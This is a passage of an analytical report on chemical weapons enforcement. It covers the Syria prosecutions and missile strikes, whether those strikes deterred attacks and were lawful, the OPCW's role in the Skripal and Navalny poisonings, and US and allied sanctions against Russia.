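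### Prosecutions and the UN evidence body

In May 2014, Russia and China also vetoed a Security Council resolution to refer the Syrian war to the International Criminal Court. Syria had signed the court's statute but never ratified it, so the court could not take up the war as a whole without either a referral or Syria's consent.

The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, found a partial way around this in December 2016 by setting up the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM) to help investigate and prosecute the most serious crimes committed in Syria since March 2011. The IIIM collects evidence and prepares case files, but it is not a court and cannot charge or arrest anyone. It depends on national prosecutors to use its files, so the Conference asked OPCW members in 2023 to support it.

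French judges have gone furthest in pursuing Assad himself. In November 2023 they issued a warrant for his arrest over the sarin attacks near Damascus in August 2013. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025, ruling that a serving head of state has immunity in foreign courts, even for such crimes. Assad had by then lost office, and with it that immunity, and French judges issued a new warrant later that month. Russia took him in when he fled, so France is unlikely to arrest him soon, but French law allows a trial in his absence.

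A criminal court can deal with cases that the OPCW cannot. The August 2013 attacks took place before Syria joined the Convention, and the IIT has no mandate to investigate them. Abdulghany stresses that the July 2026 decision to restore Syria's good standing at the OPCW did not affect any individual's criminal responsibility, and that the Secretariat still makes its information available to the IIIM. He also warns that destroying the remaining weapons could destroy evidence, so he wants inspectors to first document each site and keep samples under a proper chain of custody.

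### Sanctions and missiles from individual states

Governments that could not get a resolution through the Security Council imposed their own sanctions. On 24 April 2017, less than three weeks after the Khan Shaykhun attack, the US Treasury sanctioned 271 employees of the Scientific Studies and Research Center, the Syrian state agency behind the chemical weapons programme. As Stanley-Ryan describes them, the sanctions froze any assets these people had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with them. The European Union blacklisted Syrian officers and scientists the same year. Governments can impose such measures quickly and without anyone else's vote, but the measures hurt only people who have money abroad or want to travel there, which may not have included a government chemist in Damascus.

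The United States had already used force. On 7 April 2017, three days after the sarin attack, it fired about 60 cruise missiles at Shayrat, the airbase from which the attacking aircraft had taken off.

A year later, on 14 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at government sites in response to the chlorine attack on Douma. *Operational-Level Strikes Finally Enforce Obama's Red Line* (2018), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, said the earlier strike had targeted aircraft that could deliver chemical weapons, while the 2018 strike targeted the facilities of the chemical weapons programme itself. The commentary judged the 2018 strike a success because it reduced its targets to rubble. Brookings' *An illusory victory* called the same attack "quite limited".

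Neither strike targeted the helicopters that dropped the chlorine. Schneider and Lütkefend's *The Syrian Chemical Weapons Complex* (2020) notes that the three governments neither accused nor targeted the Tiger Forces over Douma. In 2019 the two researchers had recommended that any future strike hit the helicopter fleet and the workshops making chlorine bombs, since Syria had so few working helicopters left. They thought a single salvo of this kind would have done the most good in 2014, when Syrian government helicopters carried out at least 43 chlorine attacks in three months and no government responded with force. Nobody can test that claim now, but the criticism of the 2018 targets is reasonable, because a chlorine bomb is little more than an industrial cylinder in a metal frame and making one does not require a research centre.

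### Whether the attacks became less frequent

Schneider and Lütkefend compiled the most complete public list of chemical attacks in Syria. They reviewed 498 reports and accepted 336, about 98% of which they attributed to the government. To accept a report, they required at least one highly reliable source or two independent secondary ones. This test is looser than the OPCW's, but the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed only 20 cases of use by September 2023, too few to show a trend.

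The dated entries in their 2019 list give the following totals for government attacks on either side of the two strikes.

| Period | Government attacks | Identified as sarin | Largest campaign involving chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2016 to 6 April 2017 | 62 | 6 | Battle of Aleppo |
| 7 April 2017, the day of the first strike | 2 | 0 | |
| 8 April 2017 to 7 April 2018 | 39 | 0 | Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus |
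| 8 April 2018 to January 2019 | 0 | 0 | None |

Attacks fell by 37% in the year after the 2017 strike, but the end of the battle for Aleppo explains the whole decline. Of the 62 attacks in the year before the strike, 33 were in Aleppo province, and the last of these came on 10 December 2016, just before the government retook the city. Outside the province, attacks rose from 29 to 39 between the same two years. The government was using chlorine again within weeks of the strike.

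The case for deterrence is stronger for sarin. The list has six sarin attacks in the year before the strike and none afterwards. Investigators had not identified the chemical in 15 of the 39 later attacks, but another mass killing with sarin would have been hard to miss. Assad's government may have concluded that using sarin would lead to missile strikes and using chlorine would not. Quillen (2026), a former US intelligence analyst, observes that this was a fair reading of American behaviour until Douma. Quillen's *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons* is a review of the book of the same title by Matthew Moran, Wyn Bowen and Jeffrey Knopf.

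The period after the second strike is harder to interpret. Attacks stopped almost completely, and Schneider and Lütkefend wrote in 2019 that the United States and its allies had re-established deterrence each time. Their 2020 update, *The Syrian Regime's Approach to Chemical Warfare*, raised the total to 349 attacks and dated the last to 19 May 2019, when government forces fired chlorine rockets at rebel positions near Kbanah in the north-west.

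But the government had also just won the battle in which it had used chlorine most. Of the 39 attacks in the year before the second strike, 21 took place in 2018, and 18 of those were in and around Damascus, where the government was defeating the rebel enclave of Eastern Ghouta. Douma was the last town there to hold out. Schneider and Lütkefend's *The Strategic Terror of Chemical Weapons* (2020) reports that its rebels agreed to surrender within hours of the chemical attack there on 7 April. The missile strike came a week later, after the attack had achieved its purpose.

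Some evidence still suggests that the strike deterred chemical attacks. The Tiger Forces and their helicopters went straight on to an offensive in southern Syria that summer, and the list contains no chemical attack there, though the south had seen few earlier in the war either. The events of 2019 count somewhat against deterrence. No government responded to the Kbanah attack with force, so Assad had reason to think he could use chlorine again at little risk, yet the researchers had recorded no further attack by May 2020.

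Burke (2019), in *Should the U.S. Carry Out Punitive Strikes in Reaction to Chemical Weapons*, tried to separate these influences statistically. Using monthly data for 2017 to 2019, he found that chemical attacks tended to follow rebel territorial gains, but did not correlate significantly with the number of battles, government gains or protests. He concluded that the government used the weapons in desperation and would ignore limited strikes. He also thought that strikes heavy enough to weaken the army might help the rebels advance, and so lead to more chemical attacks.

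This explanation fits the spring of 2015, when the government was losing Idlib province and carried out 58 chlorine attacks, but not Aleppo in late 2016 or Eastern Ghouta in 2018, where the government was winning. Burke also had fewer than 36 months of data, which is not much for comparing several causes. Schneider and Lütkefend's explanation covers more cases. They think the government used chlorine to terrorise civilians in rebel towns until they fled or pressed the rebels to give up, which could help an army whether it was advancing or retreating.

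Moran, Bowen and Knopf place less weight on missiles than on what Assad stood to lose. They argue that he was willing to accept damage to a few airfields because he was fighting for survival, while the United States was defending a rule. Knopf, who teaches at Middlebury, told its interviewer, Abukins, that the strikes "never fully established deterrence" and that attacks continued until Assad thought he had won the war.

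In their account, force achieved most in 2013, when the United States threatened it but did not use it. After the sarin attacks that August, Russia feared that an American intervention would topple its ally, as had happened in Libya. Russia pressed Assad to give up his chemical weapons and in effect promised to protect him if he did, so he could hand over his declared stock without expecting to lose power. The success was partial, because Assad kept some of the arsenal and about 90% of the attacks on Schneider and Lütkefend's list came after August 2013.

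Quillen's main objection is that the theory can explain almost any outcome afterwards, by giving more weight to fear, to reassurance or to the credibility of the threat. He also argues that if Assad used chemical weapons when he felt most threatened, he should have used them in December 2024 as the rebels closed in on Damascus, but he did not. The book suggests that his army was too weak and the collapse too fast. The United States was not making threats at the time that could explain his restraint.

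The 2017 strike probably discouraged the use of sarin. The 2018 strike may have helped to end the chlorine attacks, but the fall of Eastern Ghouta would probably have made them much rarer anyway.

### Whether the strikes were lawful

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force against another state. The Charter allows two exceptions: self-defence against an armed attack and action that the Security Council has authorised. Syria had not attacked the United States, Britain or France, and the Security Council had not authorised the strikes. Stanley-Ryan therefore calls the 2017 strike illegal, and the same reasoning applies to the 2018 strikes. The Convention's collective measures cannot include force either.

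He is not very surprised that states turned to force. In his view, the drafters of treaties like the Convention give up strong enforcement so that nearly every state will join, and are then unprepared for a serious breach. Force was one of the few responses left that could have any effect. But OPCW members had not used the powers they had. They could have recommended export limits in 2017, when Stanley-Ryan thought the sarin attack already justified collective measures, but they waited more than six years.

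Britain published a legal defence of the 2018 strikes, arguing that a state may use force without the Security Council's approval to relieve extreme humanitarian suffering if the evidence is convincing, no practicable alternative exists, and the force is necessary and proportionate. The UN Charter contains no such exception, and few other governments accept one. Critics fear that powerful states would use it as a pretext.

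Britain had a good argument that the alternatives had run out, because Russia had vetoed both sanctions and the renewal of the JIM. Its claim to be relieving suffering was weaker. Douma had surrendered six days before the strikes, so the strikes could not help the people there, and OPCW inspectors had not yet examined the site. The humanitarian case depended on preventing later attacks elsewhere, and the record since then only partly supports it.

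The three governments faced no formal penalty for the strikes. Russia asked the Security Council to condemn them the same day, but only China and Bolivia voted with it. The vote showed how little sympathy there was for Assad, but it did not make the strikes legal.

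## What the OPCW did about the Skripal and Navalny poisonings

Every penalty that OPCW members imposed on Syria rested on an investigation that had named the attacker. The OPCW has no team to name attackers outside Syria, because the Conference's 2018 order covered only that country. When nerve agents poisoned Sergei Skripal and others in England in 2018, and the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020, the organisation could offer only technical assistance visits. Its experts collected samples and outside laboratories identified the poison, but others had to work out who had used it.

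### Salisbury, March 2018

Sergei Skripal was once an officer in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. A Russian court convicted him of treason, but in 2010 Russia's president pardoned him and he moved to Britain in a prisoner exchange. On 4 March 2018 he and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the centre of Salisbury. Nick Bailey, a police officer who went to their house, also fell seriously ill, but all three survived.

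The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed in a secret programme in the 1970s. Hughes (2025), a retired judge, explains how they work in *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess*. Nerves pass signals with a chemical called acetylcholine, and an enzyme controls its level. A nerve agent blocks the enzyme, so acetylcholine builds up and overstimulates the nerves. The heart slows and breathing can stop. A blood test can show that something has blocked the enzyme, but some pesticides also block it, so a specialist laboratory has to look for the traces that a particular agent leaves.

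Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down identified the agent, and the government asked the OPCW to check the result. The OPCW's main team worked in Salisbury from 21 to 23 March. It took blood from the three patients after checking their identity documents, and collected samples from contaminated sites. It also received portions of British officials' earlier samples so that its laboratories could compare the two sets. On 12 April, 39 days after the attack, the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) confirmed that Britain had identified the chemical correctly.

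The public summary does not name the chemical or mention Russia. The chemical's name and structure are in a classified report that every member state, including Russia, can read. Britain had asked for technical help with a toxic chemical, and Hart (2018) pointed out in *Confrontation at the OPCW* that identifying the culprit was outside the team's mandate. No one else at the OPCW had that mandate in April 2018 either.

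The samples could not have settled the matter anyway. The laboratories found almost no impurities in the agent. Hughes treats this as a sign that a state made it, because even a modern, well-equipped laboratory would find it very difficult to reach such purity, or to work safely, without the kind of facilities a state has. But high purity also gives chemists much less to compare. They connected the sarin used at Ltamenah with Syria's stock through its impurities and by-products.

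### Russia's proposal for a joint inquiry

Russia denied any involvement and asked for a special meeting of the Council, which took place on 4 April 2018. Russia, China and Iran proposed that Russia and Britain investigate the poisoning together, with the OPCW's help. The proposal needed 28 votes but received six, with 15 members voting against and 17 abstaining.

Russia could argue that the Convention encourages members to clear up doubts by consulting each other. Britain replied that the treaty doesn't require a victim to investigate alongside the likely attacker. Britain was right about the text, since Article IX obliges a state to answer another member's questions but doesn't entitle that member to join the state's police investigation. A joint inquiry would also have shown Russia what evidence Britain had against Russian officers.

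Still, only 15 of the Council's 41 members opposed the idea outright. Hart observed at the time that many governments were avoiding a public position on the case. Some did not want to get drawn into a quarrel between Russia and the United States, and others had no intelligence service that could assess the evidence independently. Much of that evidence was secret, so Britain was asking them to take a lot on trust.

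Dutch military intelligence later reported that in April 2018 it had caught GRU officers trying to hack into the OPCW's computers from near its headquarters. Hughes mentions the report but did not investigate it or reach a firm conclusion about it.

### Amesbury, June 2018

On 30 June 2018 Dawn Sturgess, 44, collapsed at the flat of her partner, Charlie Rowley, in Amesbury, about seven miles from Salisbury. Rowley became very ill later that day. Sturgess died on 8 July, and Rowley survived with lasting effects. Neither had any connection with the Skripals. On 11 July police found a small bottle in the flat, along with packaging that purported to be from a perfume brand.

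OPCW experts came to Britain twice more. They took blood from Rowley, observed the post-mortem on Sturgess and sampled the bottle. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) for Amesbury states that the bottle held the same chemical found in Salisbury, at a concentration of 97% to 98%.

But the laboratories could not say whether the two poisons came from the same batch. Nobody knew how Rowley or anyone else had stored the bottle, and the Salisbury samples had been exposed to moisture and the open air, which would have altered their impurities. After studying the question for longer, British scientists concluded that a single batch was highly likely. Hughes accepted this, although the OPCW had confirmed only that the chemical was the same.

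The Conference had adopted its attribution decision three days before Sturgess collapsed. Under paragraph 20, Britain could have asked for experts to help identify the attackers, but the OPCW recorded only a request for ordinary technical assistance. Britain already had a large police investigation, and it probably needed outsiders mainly to confirm its chemical findings.

### The 2019 change to the schedules

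None of the Novichoks was on the Convention's schedules in 2018. Hart explained that Western governments had long preferred not to discuss such agents openly because they feared somebody would use the information. The Salisbury attack changed their minds. In November 2019 the Conference changed the schedules for the first time, adding four entries to Schedule 1, the list with the strictest controls. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed some of the entries, and Russia proposed the others.

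The Convention already prohibited any use of a Novichok as a weapon. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) explains that the listing added a duty to declare and destroy the listed agents, including A-234, which was used on Skripal. This makes a hidden stock easier to condemn, since an accuser no longer has to start by proving what its owner meant to do with it.

The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020. Ten weeks later somebody poisoned Alexei Navalny with a similar chemical that was not among them.

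### What the Sturgess inquiry found

In Britain, a public inquiry that began in March 2022 was responsible for determining who carried out the Salisbury and Amesbury poisonings. It replaced an inquest because a coroner may not rely on secret evidence. Its chair, Hughes, heard 40 witnesses in public in late 2024 and others in closed sessions, and reported in December 2025. He used the word "sure" only for facts proved beyond reasonable doubt, which is the standard in criminal courts and far stricter than the IIT's "reasonable grounds".

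Hughes was sure that two men using the names Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov carried out the attack, with the support of a third, Sergey Fedotov. All three belonged to the GRU. Petrov and Boshirov went to the area around Skripal's house four times in two days. They put Novichok on the handle of his front door, most probably at about midday on 4 March, and flew back to Moscow that night. They left behind the bottle of Novichok that killed Sturgess. Rowley, who often searched bins for things to sell, could not remember where he had found it. Hughes thought Rowley had probably picked it up within days of the attack and kept it unopened for months.

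Hughes did not think the three men had acted on a private grudge, because they needed access to a closely guarded poison and would have been overturning a presidential pardon. He also accepted a senior British diplomat's evidence that Russian officials would not risk an international crisis without approval from above. He concluded that the attack would not have happened without President Putin's approval.

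The evidence against the two men in Salisbury is very strong. Their link to Putin is inferred from how the Russian state works and partly from closed evidence that outsiders can't assess. That inference is reasonable, but it is a different kind of proof from camera footage of two men near a house. The inquiry had no power to convict anyone, and Russia did not take part in it.

Hughes was also sure that Russia had held Novichoks when it joined the Convention in 1997 and still held them in 2018, which means its declaration to the OPCW was false. No OPCW organ has made that finding.

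### Russia's case over Salisbury

The Russian embassy in London called the attack "a blatant provocation by the British authorities". Hughes went through the embassy's arguments and accepted some of what it said. Hughes agreed, for example, that Boris Johnson had misrepresented Putin's 2010 remarks about what happens to traitors as a threat to kill. Hughes was also willing to assume, for the sake of argument, that Britain had some Novichok, since the Convention allows small quantities for protective research.

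The theory of a British plot fails mainly because of its timing. British officials would have had to choose Skripal as the victim after the two Russians set off for Salisbury on Saturday, and they could not have known that the men would return the next day. Skripal, his daughter and a neighbour all entered through his front door that Saturday evening and none fell ill, so the poison was not yet on the door handle.

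Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, raised a more technical objection. He said that one of the OPCW's laboratories had found a substance in the Salisbury samples that was not part of Russian nerve agents. This was misleading, because the laboratories had found a chemical that the OPCW added to the material it sent them, as a check on their work. The chemical was related to an incapacitating agent called BZ.

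Russia had also asked for samples but did not get any. Hughes found the refusal unsurprising, given the risk that a suspect would tamper with the samples or misreport the results. Russia could read the OPCW's classified report, but it had to accept or reject the laboratories' findings without testing the samples itself.

### Navalny's blood and the laboratory result of 2020

Navalny was Russia's best-known opposition politician when he fell ill on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow on 20 August 2020. The pilot landed at Omsk, where doctors treated him for two days before he left for the Charité hospital in Berlin. On 2 September the German government announced that tests had found a Novichok. Two days later it asked the OPCW for technical assistance.

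A team reached Germany the next day. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020), German officials limited its task to collecting samples from Navalny and gave it no further information. Hospital staff took his blood and urine samples on 6 September while the OPCW's experts watched. The samples went to two laboratories only after Germany made a further request on 11 September, and Germany decided to make a summary public. A government that invites the OPCW therefore controls how much it examines, when the analysis starts and who sees the results.

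The laboratories found that Navalny had been exposed to a chemical that blocks the same enzyme as other nerve agents. It resembled two entries that members had added to Schedule 1 the year before, but was not on the list. The OPCW did not use the word Novichok or discuss who had exposed him to the chemical, where or when. Director-General Arias called the results "a matter of grave concern" (OPCW, 2020).

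The Russian government called the Navalny case a "pre-planned conspiracy scenario" and suggested that the two laboratories had ties to Western military structures, Sputnik reported. It maintained that doctors in Omsk had found no poison, but it has never explained what else put Navalny, then 44, into a coma during a flight. *Poisoning of Alexei Navalny*, a Council of Europe report by the French parliamentarian Maire (2022), counts five separate tests on the poison.

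Russia's question about where the exposure took place was a better one. The OPCW took its samples 17 days after Navalny fell ill, when he had been in Germany for more than two weeks, so the samples alone could not rule out that he was poisoned there. His medical history makes this very unlikely. He was already in a coma when his plane landed at Omsk, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's own chronology records that the Berlin doctors reported signs of this type of poisoning on 24 August, two days after he left Omsk. But that evidence came from hospitals, and the OPCW's team had no instructions to collect it.

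In October 2020, Putin said he had personally asked prosecutors whether Navalny could travel despite the legal restrictions on him. He suggested that a government trying to kill a man would not send him abroad for treatment. The argument has some force, but Navalny's family and the foreign press were watching the hospital before he left, and keeping him there would also have looked suspicious.

### Why the OPCW never went to Russia

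On 23 September 2020, Russia invoked Article IX of the Convention to demand that Germany hand over its test results and samples within ten days, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*. On 1 October, it asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit of its own.

Arias answered that a team could leave at short notice if Russia met the necessary legal requirements and Navalny consented to the experts seeing his medical file and the samples that Russia held. The OPCW's *Case of Mr Alexei Navalny* describes these terms as consistent with those for Germany, where he had given his consent. The two sides exchanged letters until March 2021 but never agreed.

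Russia and the OPCW had different visits in mind. The Russian Federation (2022) wanted its own specialists to analyse the Omsk samples together with the OPCW's and compare the results with those from Berlin. It said the Secretariat "did not rise to the occasion". The comparison would have been useful because the Omsk samples were the earliest anyone had, and analysing them would have tested Russia's claim that they contained no poison. But in Salisbury and Berlin the OPCW had sent its samples to independent laboratories. A shared analysis would have given Russia, the main suspect, a role in producing the finding, or at least a chance to block it.

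On 5 October 2021, 45 member states asked Russia under Article IX what it had done to investigate Navalny's poisoning and why it had not accepted the OPCW's standard terms for a visit. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry, Russia replied two days later and put its own questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, which it said had never answered them properly. The reply met Article IX's ten-day deadline even though the 45 governments learned very little from it, because the article has no test of whether a reply is adequate.

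The Russian Federation (2022) also complained that the countries whose laboratories had tested Navalny's samples would not release the poison's formula so that members could add it to the schedules. Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since a published formula might help somebody make the agent, but the complaint had some basis. The OPCW's summaries on Salisbury and Amesbury stated that all members could consult the full classified report, while its summary on Navalny made no such offer. Germany later declassified its original request for help, which the OPCW (2021) published in August of that year.

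Some outside bodies went further than the OPCW. Two UN human rights experts concluded in 2021 that Russia was responsible for trying to kill Navalny. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had failed to investigate the poisoning properly, though it did not decide who had poisoned him.

### Navalny's death and the frog toxin

Navalny returned to Russia in January 2021, and the authorities jailed him. He died in an Arctic penal colony on 16 February 2024. Russia said he died of natural causes.

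Almost two years later, on 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that laboratories had found epibatidine in samples taken from him. Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026) reports that the samples were smuggled out of Russia. Epibatidine is a toxin from the skin of South American frogs, and chemists can also make it. It imitates acetylcholine, whereas a Novichok blocks the enzyme that breaks acetylcholine down. A test for a blocked enzyme, like the one that first alerted the doctors in Berlin, would therefore miss epibatidine.

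In the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), the five governments called the presence of epibatidine conclusively confirmed, but called poisoning "highly likely" to be the cause of death. They blamed Russia because Navalny died in its custody, so it had "the means, the motive and opportunity" to poison him.

If the laboratory result is right, that reasoning is persuasive, because the frogs do not live in Russia and very few people can reach a prisoner in an Arctic penal colony. But the public evidence is thinner than in the earlier cases. In 2018 and 2020, OPCW experts checked the patients' identities and watched over the samples from the start. In 2026, the five governments relied on national laboratories and did not publish the data or say how the samples had reached them. A DNA comparison could show that the tissue was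 Navalny's, but it could not rule out that someone had added the toxin after the tissue left Russia. Agreement among several laboratories doesn't remove that doubt if their samples came by the same route.

Russia's representative at the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, dismissed the accusation within three days as "absurd insinuations" (Meduza, *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note*, 2026). He also argued that epibatidine falls outside the Convention and that the OPCW could not consider the matter (Kyiv Post, *‘Absurd Insinuations’*).

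The legal argument is wrong because Article II covers any toxic chemical regardless of its origin, and two natural poisons, ricin and saxitoxin, have been on Schedule 1 since the beginning. A toxin can come under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the treaty on biological weapons, and the five governments accused Russia of breaking both. The UK government told the Council in March that the Director-General had confirmed epibatidine comes under the Convention.

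At the same Council session, Germany's deputy representative said in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026) that Russia's mission was now blaming Western secret services for the poisoning, which would be hard to reconcile with a natural death. Korczynski went too far in saying that the case showed Russia had developed a second undeclared chemical weapons programme, alongside Novichok. One dose of a toxin that a good chemist can make is much weaker evidence of a programme than of a murder. In February the five governments had said only that they were concerned Russia had not destroyed all its chemical weapons.

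### The questions put to Russia in 2026

The five governments used the Article IX procedure that goes through the Council. The request went to Russia on 5 March 2026, and by 13 March the Council's chair was circulating Russia's answer, in the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026). France sent a further note on the matter in May.

The Czech Republic (2026) supported the request and reminded the Council that members were still waiting for a credible explanation of the 2020 poisoning and for answers about Sturgess and the Skripals. On 8 July Tarabrin told the Council that Russia gives all its explanations on time and in the same style as the questions. He said it was practically impossible to have a professional discussion with delegations that wanted a confession and offered no facts, according to RIA Novosti's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности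 России сотрудничать* (2026). The next day the Council restored Syria's voting rights.

Both sides may be describing the exchange accurately, since Russia replies by the deadline but its accusers do not get the information they ask for. By December 2026 no organ of the OPCW had ruled on who poisoned the Skripals, Sturgess or Navalny. The five governments could ask the Council to demand a further answer or seek a special session, but Russia can again reply without giving the information requested.

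Hart hoped in 2018 that technical findings would accumulate until most states agreed on who was responsible. That has happened only to a limited degree, since the 45 states that questioned Russia in 2021 were less than a quarter of the OPCW's members.

### Investigating an attack on the suspect's own territory

The chemical analysis was equally good in Salisbury and Berlin, but in the Salisbury case the British government also controlled the place where the attack happened and wanted the culprits found. Its police could collect camera footage, phone records and travel documents, seal off Skripal's house and search Rowley's flat. Britain let the OPCW's experts take samples at the scene and attend a post-mortem. Without the police work, the same laboratory results would have shown only that three people in Salisbury and two in Amesbury had come into contact with the same rare poison.

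Germany could give the OPCW access only to Navalny himself, because the hotel in Tomsk, the aircraft, the Omsk doctors and their samples were all in Russia. Under paragraph 20, only Russia could ask for help in identifying the attackers, in 2020 and again in 2024, because Navalny was on Russian territory both times.

Syria under Assad also shut investigators out, and the IIT still named its air force as the attacker. But most of those attacks hit rebel-held towns, where residents could film the craters, keep bomb fragments and carry samples across the border, and spotters listened for helicopters. Navalny died in a place where the government controlled the guards, the doctors, the cameras and the body. An IIT with a mandate for Russia would have had few of the sources it used in Syria.

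A challenge inspection would oblige Russia to let inspectors in. Inspectors at the penal colony would arrive more than two years after Navalny's death and would have little chance of finding traces of a toxin that can kill in tiny amounts. A laboratory would be a better target, because equipment, records and staff are harder to remove than a single dose. But the government requesting the inspection would have to name the site, and if it chose the wrong one, Russia could present the lack of evidence there as proof of its innocence.

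## The penalties states imposed for the poisonings

Governments acting on their own authority imposed every penalty Russia has faced for the poisonings of the Skripals, Sturgess and Navalny, and the OPCW imposed none. These governments expelled Russian diplomats, restricted Russia's borrowing and imports, and froze the assets of officers and scientists. Because they didn't need an OPCW finding or a vote in The Hague, the quickest measures came within days.

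### The expulsions of March 2018

On 14 March 2018, ten days after the attack in Salisbury, Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that Britain would expel 23 Russian diplomats. She called them "undeclared intelligence officers" and gave them a week to leave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain to expel 23 Russian diplomats over poison attack* (2018). Analysts cited in The National's *Britain expels 23 Russian diplomats over nerve agent attack* estimated that the 23 made up about 40% of Russia's diplomats in the country. Britain had expelled only four after Russian agents used radioactive poison to kill the former spy Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006.

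International law lets a government expel any foreign diplomat at any time without explaining why, so a government can act before investigators have finished. Britain's allies announced most of their expulsions on 26 March, 17 days before the OPCW confirmed which chemical the attackers had used.

The United States expelled 60 Russians and ordered Russia to close its consulate in Seattle. Twelve of them worked at Russia's mission to the United Nations, and US officials accused those twelve of "aggressive collection" of intelligence, according to MPR News' *Diplomats ousted* (2018). A European diplomat told Axios that the United States chose the number after Britain said European countries would probably expel about 60 in total (*U.K. floated idea of 60 Russian expulsions*, 2018).

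Each European government expelled far fewer. According to CTV News' *List of countries expelling Russian diplomats*, Ukraine expelled 13, the most in Europe after Britain, while Germany, France and Poland expelled four each. NATO withdrew the accreditation of seven people at Russia's mission to the alliance and rejected three pending applications.

Britain, the United States and at least 26 other countries expelled more than 150 Russians in total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia, the Skripal Poisoning, and U.S. Sanctions* (2019). Britain and the United States expelled 83 of them, so the other countries expelled fewer than three each on average. Those smaller expulsions were more a gesture of support for Britain than a serious loss for Russia.

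Russia retaliated by expelling 23 British diplomats and withdrawing its permission for a British consulate in St Petersburg, according to DW's *Russia to expel 23 British diplomats in spy-poisoning row*. It then retaliated against the other countries too. Russia and the countries punishing it expelled 342 people in total, 189 of them expelled by Russia, according to Al Jazeera's *Skripal case diplomatic expulsions in numbers*. The countries punishing Russia therefore had a similar number of people expelled as Russia did, 36 more in all.

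### How the American sanctions law works

The US Congress passed the Chemical and Biological Weapons Control and Warfare Elimination Act in 1991. It requires sanctions against any government that the president determines has used a chemical weapon in violation of international law, or has used a lethal chemical weapon against its own people. Since 1993 the secretary of state has made this determination on the president's behalf. The law allows 60 days for it after the administration receives persuasive information that an attack may have happened.

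The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sanctions on Russia* sets out what follows:

- **At once,** the administration must end arms sales, military financing, government credit and most foreign aid. It must also refuse export licences for weapons and for goods that it controls for national security reasons.
- **Within three months,** the president must certify to Congress that the offending government has stopped using such weapons, has given reliable assurances for the future, and will allow on-site inspections by impartial observers (or that there is some other reliable way to check).
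- **Without that certificate,** the president must choose at least three further penalties from a list of six. The choices are opposing loans from international institutions, banning American bank loans to the government, banning most other exports, restricting imports, downgrading diplomatic relations, and moving to suspend flights by state-owned airlines.

The sanctions last for at least a year. To lift them, the president has to certify that the government meets all the conditions in the three-month test and is also compensating the victims.

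On paper, these sanctions are far harsher than anything the OPCW can impose, and no other country can veto them. But the administration decides when to make a determination, and it can waive any of the sanctions if it finds that a waiver is essential to national security and gives Congress 15 days' notice, or if the offending government has fundamentally changed its leaders or policies.

Earlier cases show how much discretion the United States has over penalties for chemical weapons use. In 2013 the State Department determined that Syria had used chemical weapons, but decided for national security reasons to apply the sanctions case by case. In February 2018 it determined that North Korea had used a nerve agent to kill Kim Jong Nam, its leader's half-brother, in Malaysia. Most of the resulting sanctions duplicated existing ones.

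### What the United States applied and what it waived

The Trump administration said on 12 April 2018 that it agreed Russia was responsible for the Salisbury attack. The same month it certified that Russia was violating the Convention, as the U.S. Department of State's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) records. But Secretary of State Mike Pompeo did not make the determination that triggers sanctions until 6 August. The administration had already concluded that Russia was responsible, so a lack of evidence can hardly explain the delay.

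The first sanctions followed on 27 August, with large exemptions. The State Department waived the ban on foreign aid and allowed exports for space cooperation, commercial space launches and civil aviation safety, as well as exports to commercial customers and foreign-owned companies in Russia. It refused exports of sensitive goods to the Russian state and state-owned companies, but the law firm Dechert pointed out that officials had already been doing this informally (*U.S. Moves Cautiously to Impose Mandated Sanctions Against Russia*). Brown Cripps and Dykhouse, writing for the law firm Freshfields, thought the sanctions were unlikely to have a widespread impact.

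On 6 November the State Department told Congress that it could not certify that Russia had met the conditions. The law then required further penalties, but officials argued that it set no deadline for finishing their consultations with Congress about them. Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the lack of a plan or even a timeline unacceptable, according to The Moscow Times' *US Opens Door to New Russia Sanctions After Skripal Attack*.

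Nearly nine months later, on 2 August 2019, the administration announced three penalties:

- The United States would oppose loans to Russia from international institutions.
- American banks could no longer lend the Russian state any currency except roubles, or buy new bonds from it in other currencies.
- Officials would normally refuse licences for exports with possible uses in chemical or biological weapons.

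The State Department said this could cut Russia off from billions of dollars of business. But banks could still buy the same bonds from other investors, lend to the state in roubles and deal with state-owned companies.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Sanctions Russia for Chemical Weapons Use* notes that the Trump administration chose not to start the process after Navalny's poisoning in August 2020. The Biden administration started it on 2 March 2021, six weeks after taking office. It again exempted foreign aid, space cooperation and several kinds of export, though it allowed commercial space launches only until September. The exemptions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Russia* (2021) no longer include sales to ordinary commercial customers.

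The Biden administration also used other laws to sanction three research institutes and seven senior officials, including the director of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, whose officers US intelligence blamed for the attack. It also sanctioned the FSB and the GRU, but both were already under similar sanctions.

The United States imposed the further penalties on 20 August 2021, about eleven weeks late. It repeated the limits on loans and bonds, tightened controls on exports of nuclear and missile technology, and banned imports of Russian firearms and ammunition. It had already extended the bond limits to rouble bonds that April, under a separate order.

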